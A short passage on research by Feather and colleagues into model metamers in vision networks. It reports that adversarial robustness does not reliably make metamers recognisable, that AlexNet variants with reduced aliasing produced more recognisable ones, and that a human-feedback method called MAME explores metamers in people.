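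That explanation is incomplete, because resistance to attacks is not enough to make a network's features readable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well. The one they had changed to reduce distortions when the network shrinks the image had much more recognisable metamers.

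Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that much of what makes these images strange is specific to the network that produced them. They could not run the same search on people because it requires access to the system's internal responses. *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration) instead uses feedback from human perception to explore metamers.
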